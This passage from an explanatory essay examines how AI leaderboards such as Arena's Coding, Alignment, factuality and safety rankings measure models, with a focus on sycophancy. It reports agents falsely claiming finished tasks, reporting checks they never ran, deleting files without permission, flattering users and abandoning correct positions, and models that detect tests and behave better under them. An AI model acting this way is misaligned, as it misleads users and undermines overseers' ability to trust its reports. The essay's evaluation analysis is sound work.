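Still, these users have better evidence than someone comparing two replies in a battle. They can run the program or open the spreadsheet before clicking "approve", like the shoppers in the delayed-rating experiment, who found out what they had bought before rating the chatbot again.

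Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much the choice of signals matters. On 22 November, after more than a million sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points over Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, it was only four points ahead of Opus and eight behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of its lead must have come from the other signals, which were praise, steerability and reliability with commands. Perhaps Fable recovers from errors unusually well, or people just like working with it. A buyer who only wants finished tasks might prefer Sonnet, which cost about a quarter as much per task.

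### The Alignment Index

While studying these sessions, Arena noticed a behaviour it calls bluffing, in which an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. In October 2026 it began scoring this, along with two other faults, in a separate Alignment Index. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on Arena's latest funding, describes the three signals:

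- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something the user didn't ask for.
- **False attribution:** it credits a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- **Deceptive completion:** it claims to have finished a task when it hasn't.

Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. xAI's Grok 4.7 and several OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked near the top. Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Newer generations generally did better than older ones, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run.

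The index measures different strengths from the coding board, where GPT-6.1 Sol ranked only 13th in November, though some of the models above it were newer.

Deceptive completion, where an agent falsely claims to have finished a task, is the signal closest to flattery. Users hope to hear "All the tests pass", and someone who doesn't check may approve the work and thank the agent. A score that penalises such false claims removes some of the reward for making them.

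But none of the three signals measures agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose someone is convinced that their website is slow because of its database, when the real cause is oversized images. An agent could agree, tune the database as instructed, and accurately report what it had done. The website would still be slow, but the agent would have completed the task it was given, taken no unauthorised action and misattributed nothing.

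Arena found that agents sometimes push back against users but rarely stick to their position, a habit it calls "bluster". Counting how often an agent abandons a correct position would measure sycophancy directly, and Arena already has the sessions to do it. But neither ranking used bluster as a signal.

### Checking the facts in a chat

Arena's factuality measure, introduced in July 2026, applies to ordinary chat and to chat with web search. Arena randomly samples battles, splits each answer into individual claims, and keeps those that are objective and can be verified online. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using claims whose accuracy it already knows.

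The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. With *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> for the two averages, A's result is:

$$y_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p_A - p_B)/T}}$$

The constant *T* sets how decisive a given gap is. Arena chose *T* so that factual results vary about as much as human votes. Arena then finds the ratings that best fit both, weighting votes at 75% and factual results at 25%.

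By launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims, about 1.3 million of them from the text board. Roughly 87% of the text board's claims were true. Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores, so popularity with voters is a poor predictor of a model's accuracy.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Preference scores had been climbing at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models had become steadily more factual. This pattern would make sense if companies were improving whatever voters notice, but it isn't specific evidence of flattery, since clearer writing or more useful detail can also win votes.

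When only one of two answers makes checkable claims, Arena calls the comparison a tie if the claims are true and counts that answer as the loser if they are false. This is meant to avoid penalizing a model that makes no claims when it lacks the information, but it also means that an answer can't win by making true claims when the other makes none.

In the retirement plan example, the answer that points out the effect of inflation makes a claim that Arena can verify. The answer that praises the plan offers an opinion and a prediction about one person's finances, which a search agent can't look up. The factual result is a tie, so the votes determine which answer wins.

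When flattery contains no false claims, the blend only slightly reduces the advantage it gives. A model that gains 20 points from flattery wins about 53% of votes. If it ties on facts, its blended share is about 52%, and it keeps 15 of the 20 points.

### When wrong answers count as losses

Under a stricter rule, a wrong answer couldn't beat a right one, whatever the voter chose. Suppose model A wins 55% of the votes in 1,000 battles against model B on questions with known answers.

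| Battles | Number | Votes A won | A's wins under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 740 | 420 | 420 |
| Only A wrong | 200 | 90 | 0 |
| Only B wrong | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 480 |

On votes alone, A leads B by 35 rating points. Under the stricter rule, A wins 48% of battles and trails by 14 points. The reversal comes mostly from the 90 battles in which voters picked A's wrong answer over B's right one.

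Arena's 25% weight wouldn't have changed the order. Treat the 740 battles in the first row as factual ties, worth half a win each, and A's factual share is (370 + 60) ÷ 1,000, or 43%. With only two models, the blended result is just a weighted average:

$$0.75 \times 55\% + 0.25 \times 43\% = 52\%$$

A's lead shrinks from 35 points to 14. B would overtake A only if the weight on facts exceeded about 42%.

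A heavier weight has drawbacks too. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls its own checking "very pedantic" and compares a detailed answer that is 90% true with a short one that is entirely true. Most people would find the first more helpful unless the stakes were very high. At launch, the adjustment was off by default and visitors couldn't change its weight, so most people still saw the ranking without it.

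### Tests beside the votes

An operator can keep the two separate. Prolific also publishes *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a leaderboard that tests 37 behaviours, including sycophancy. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), the paper behind it, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that a single general factor explained much of the variation across behaviours. A model that is honest about unfinished work may therefore also be less sycophantic. But Gemini had opposite results on two sycophancy tests, so one behaviour may not reliably predict another.

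Separate scores let a buyer see when a popular model gives in easily to users. But they put less pressure on developers than a single combined score would, because a company can advertise its rank on one leaderboard and ignore the other.

Alternatively, an operator could add questions whose answers it knows to its battles. Arena's newest board, an agent safety ranking published on 3 December 2026, comes close to this. Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and found 735. It gave these to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran each request five times in an isolated environment. Other models judged the results. The tested models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with a range from 3.6% to 44.2%.

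The same method would work for sycophancy. Instead of dangerous requests, Arena could look for conversations in which the user was demonstrably wrong, replay them to every model, and count how often each model agreed with the user. Repeating each conversation would be worthwhile, because in the safety test the average compliance rate rose from 15% to 28.8% when Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of five attempts.

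A test of how often models accept mistakes would need fewer trials than voting does. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that accepts 10% of mistakes from one that accepts 15%, an operator needs to ask each model about 680 questions. With voting, an operator needs about 2,400 battles to have the same chance of detecting a 20-point rating difference between two models.

### Advice without an answer key

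Checks work best on code and facts, while people are most exposed to flattery when they ask about a business idea or a quarrel. About a quarter of the battles sampled from the text board contained no checkable claim. In many of the rest, the checkable part may not be what matters, as with the retirement plan.

This objection is right about Arena's current measures, but it doesn't rule out scoring advice by its outcome. An operator can plant a flaw in a business plan and see whether the model mentions it, or check whether the model sides with both people in the same quarrel. Neither test requires knowing the best advice. People would still have to judge the subtler cases, where a reply mentions the flaw but plays it down.

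### Can AI judges do the checking?

Nobody could check millions of claims by hand, so most of these designs rely on language models, which have their own biases. Arena found that AI judges pick their own answers far more often than people pick those answers. In the experiment with paired answers by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges, unlike people, usually chose the sycophantic version. Replacing voters with AI judges that pick their favourite could therefore make the problem worse.

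Asking a model judge whether a claim is true is a different task, because the judge can look the claim up and its answer can be compared with a known one. A judge's preference for its own answers may also be deserved, since strong models often write better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies had trouble telling bias from good judgment because they mostly used subjective tasks. Questions with a correct answer make the two easier to separate.

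Behaviour is harder to judge than facts. *Pressure Reveals Character* warns that judging it takes interpretation, which may be unreliable or biased whether people or AI systems do it. The researchers behind Prolific's alignment leaderboard therefore checked their AI judge's scores against those of human judges. This is sensible, but an AI judge that agrees with people overall can still misjudge whether a particular reply was sycophantic.

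Ordinary grading software can fail as well. Liu (2026) audited two well-maintained agent leaderboards in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. On one set of tasks, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than one designed for airline customer service because it often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader. About half of its attempts went ungraded and counted as failures, and grading them closed the gap. Elsewhere, software that misread four files cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error.

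Liu found these errors using only the leaderboards' published records, and the maintainers of one leaderboard confirmed the errors in theirs within five weeks. Checks have an advantage over votes because an outsider can rerun a check and show that it was wrong, while a vote leaves no record of what the voter overlooked. This advantage depends on operators publishing the records, including the share of attempts they graded.

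### Will developers game the new measures?

Developers train for any score they care about, and fixed tests are especially vulnerable to this because their questions can leak. One defence is to keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many tests into a single index, now bases 60% of it on tests with private questions or withheld answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's test of factual accuracy, uses both public and private questions. A model that did much better on the public ones would appear to have trained on them.

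Secrecy doesn't help if a model can detect that it's being tested and behaves better during tests. IT之家 reports that Arena gives this as a reason to measure real sessions, which the Alignment Index does. Replaying conversations in an isolated environment, as in the December safety ranking, gives a model more chance to detect the test.

A company that trains its model to score well on factuality will probably end up with one that makes fewer false claims, which its users would want anyway. Training for votes could make the model more accurate, but it could also just make it more agreeable.

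The easiest way to game the factuality score is to make fewer claims, since a model can't lose on facts if it states none. Arena relies on votes to prevent this. That should work against a model that refuses or says nothing useful, because people dislike empty answers. Artificial Analysis scores accuracy separately from how well a model avoids false answers, so a model that doesn't answer loses points for accuracy. Neither method helps much when a model responds to someone's plan with warm encouragement and no checkable claims, because voters may well like the response and there is no answer key to check it against.
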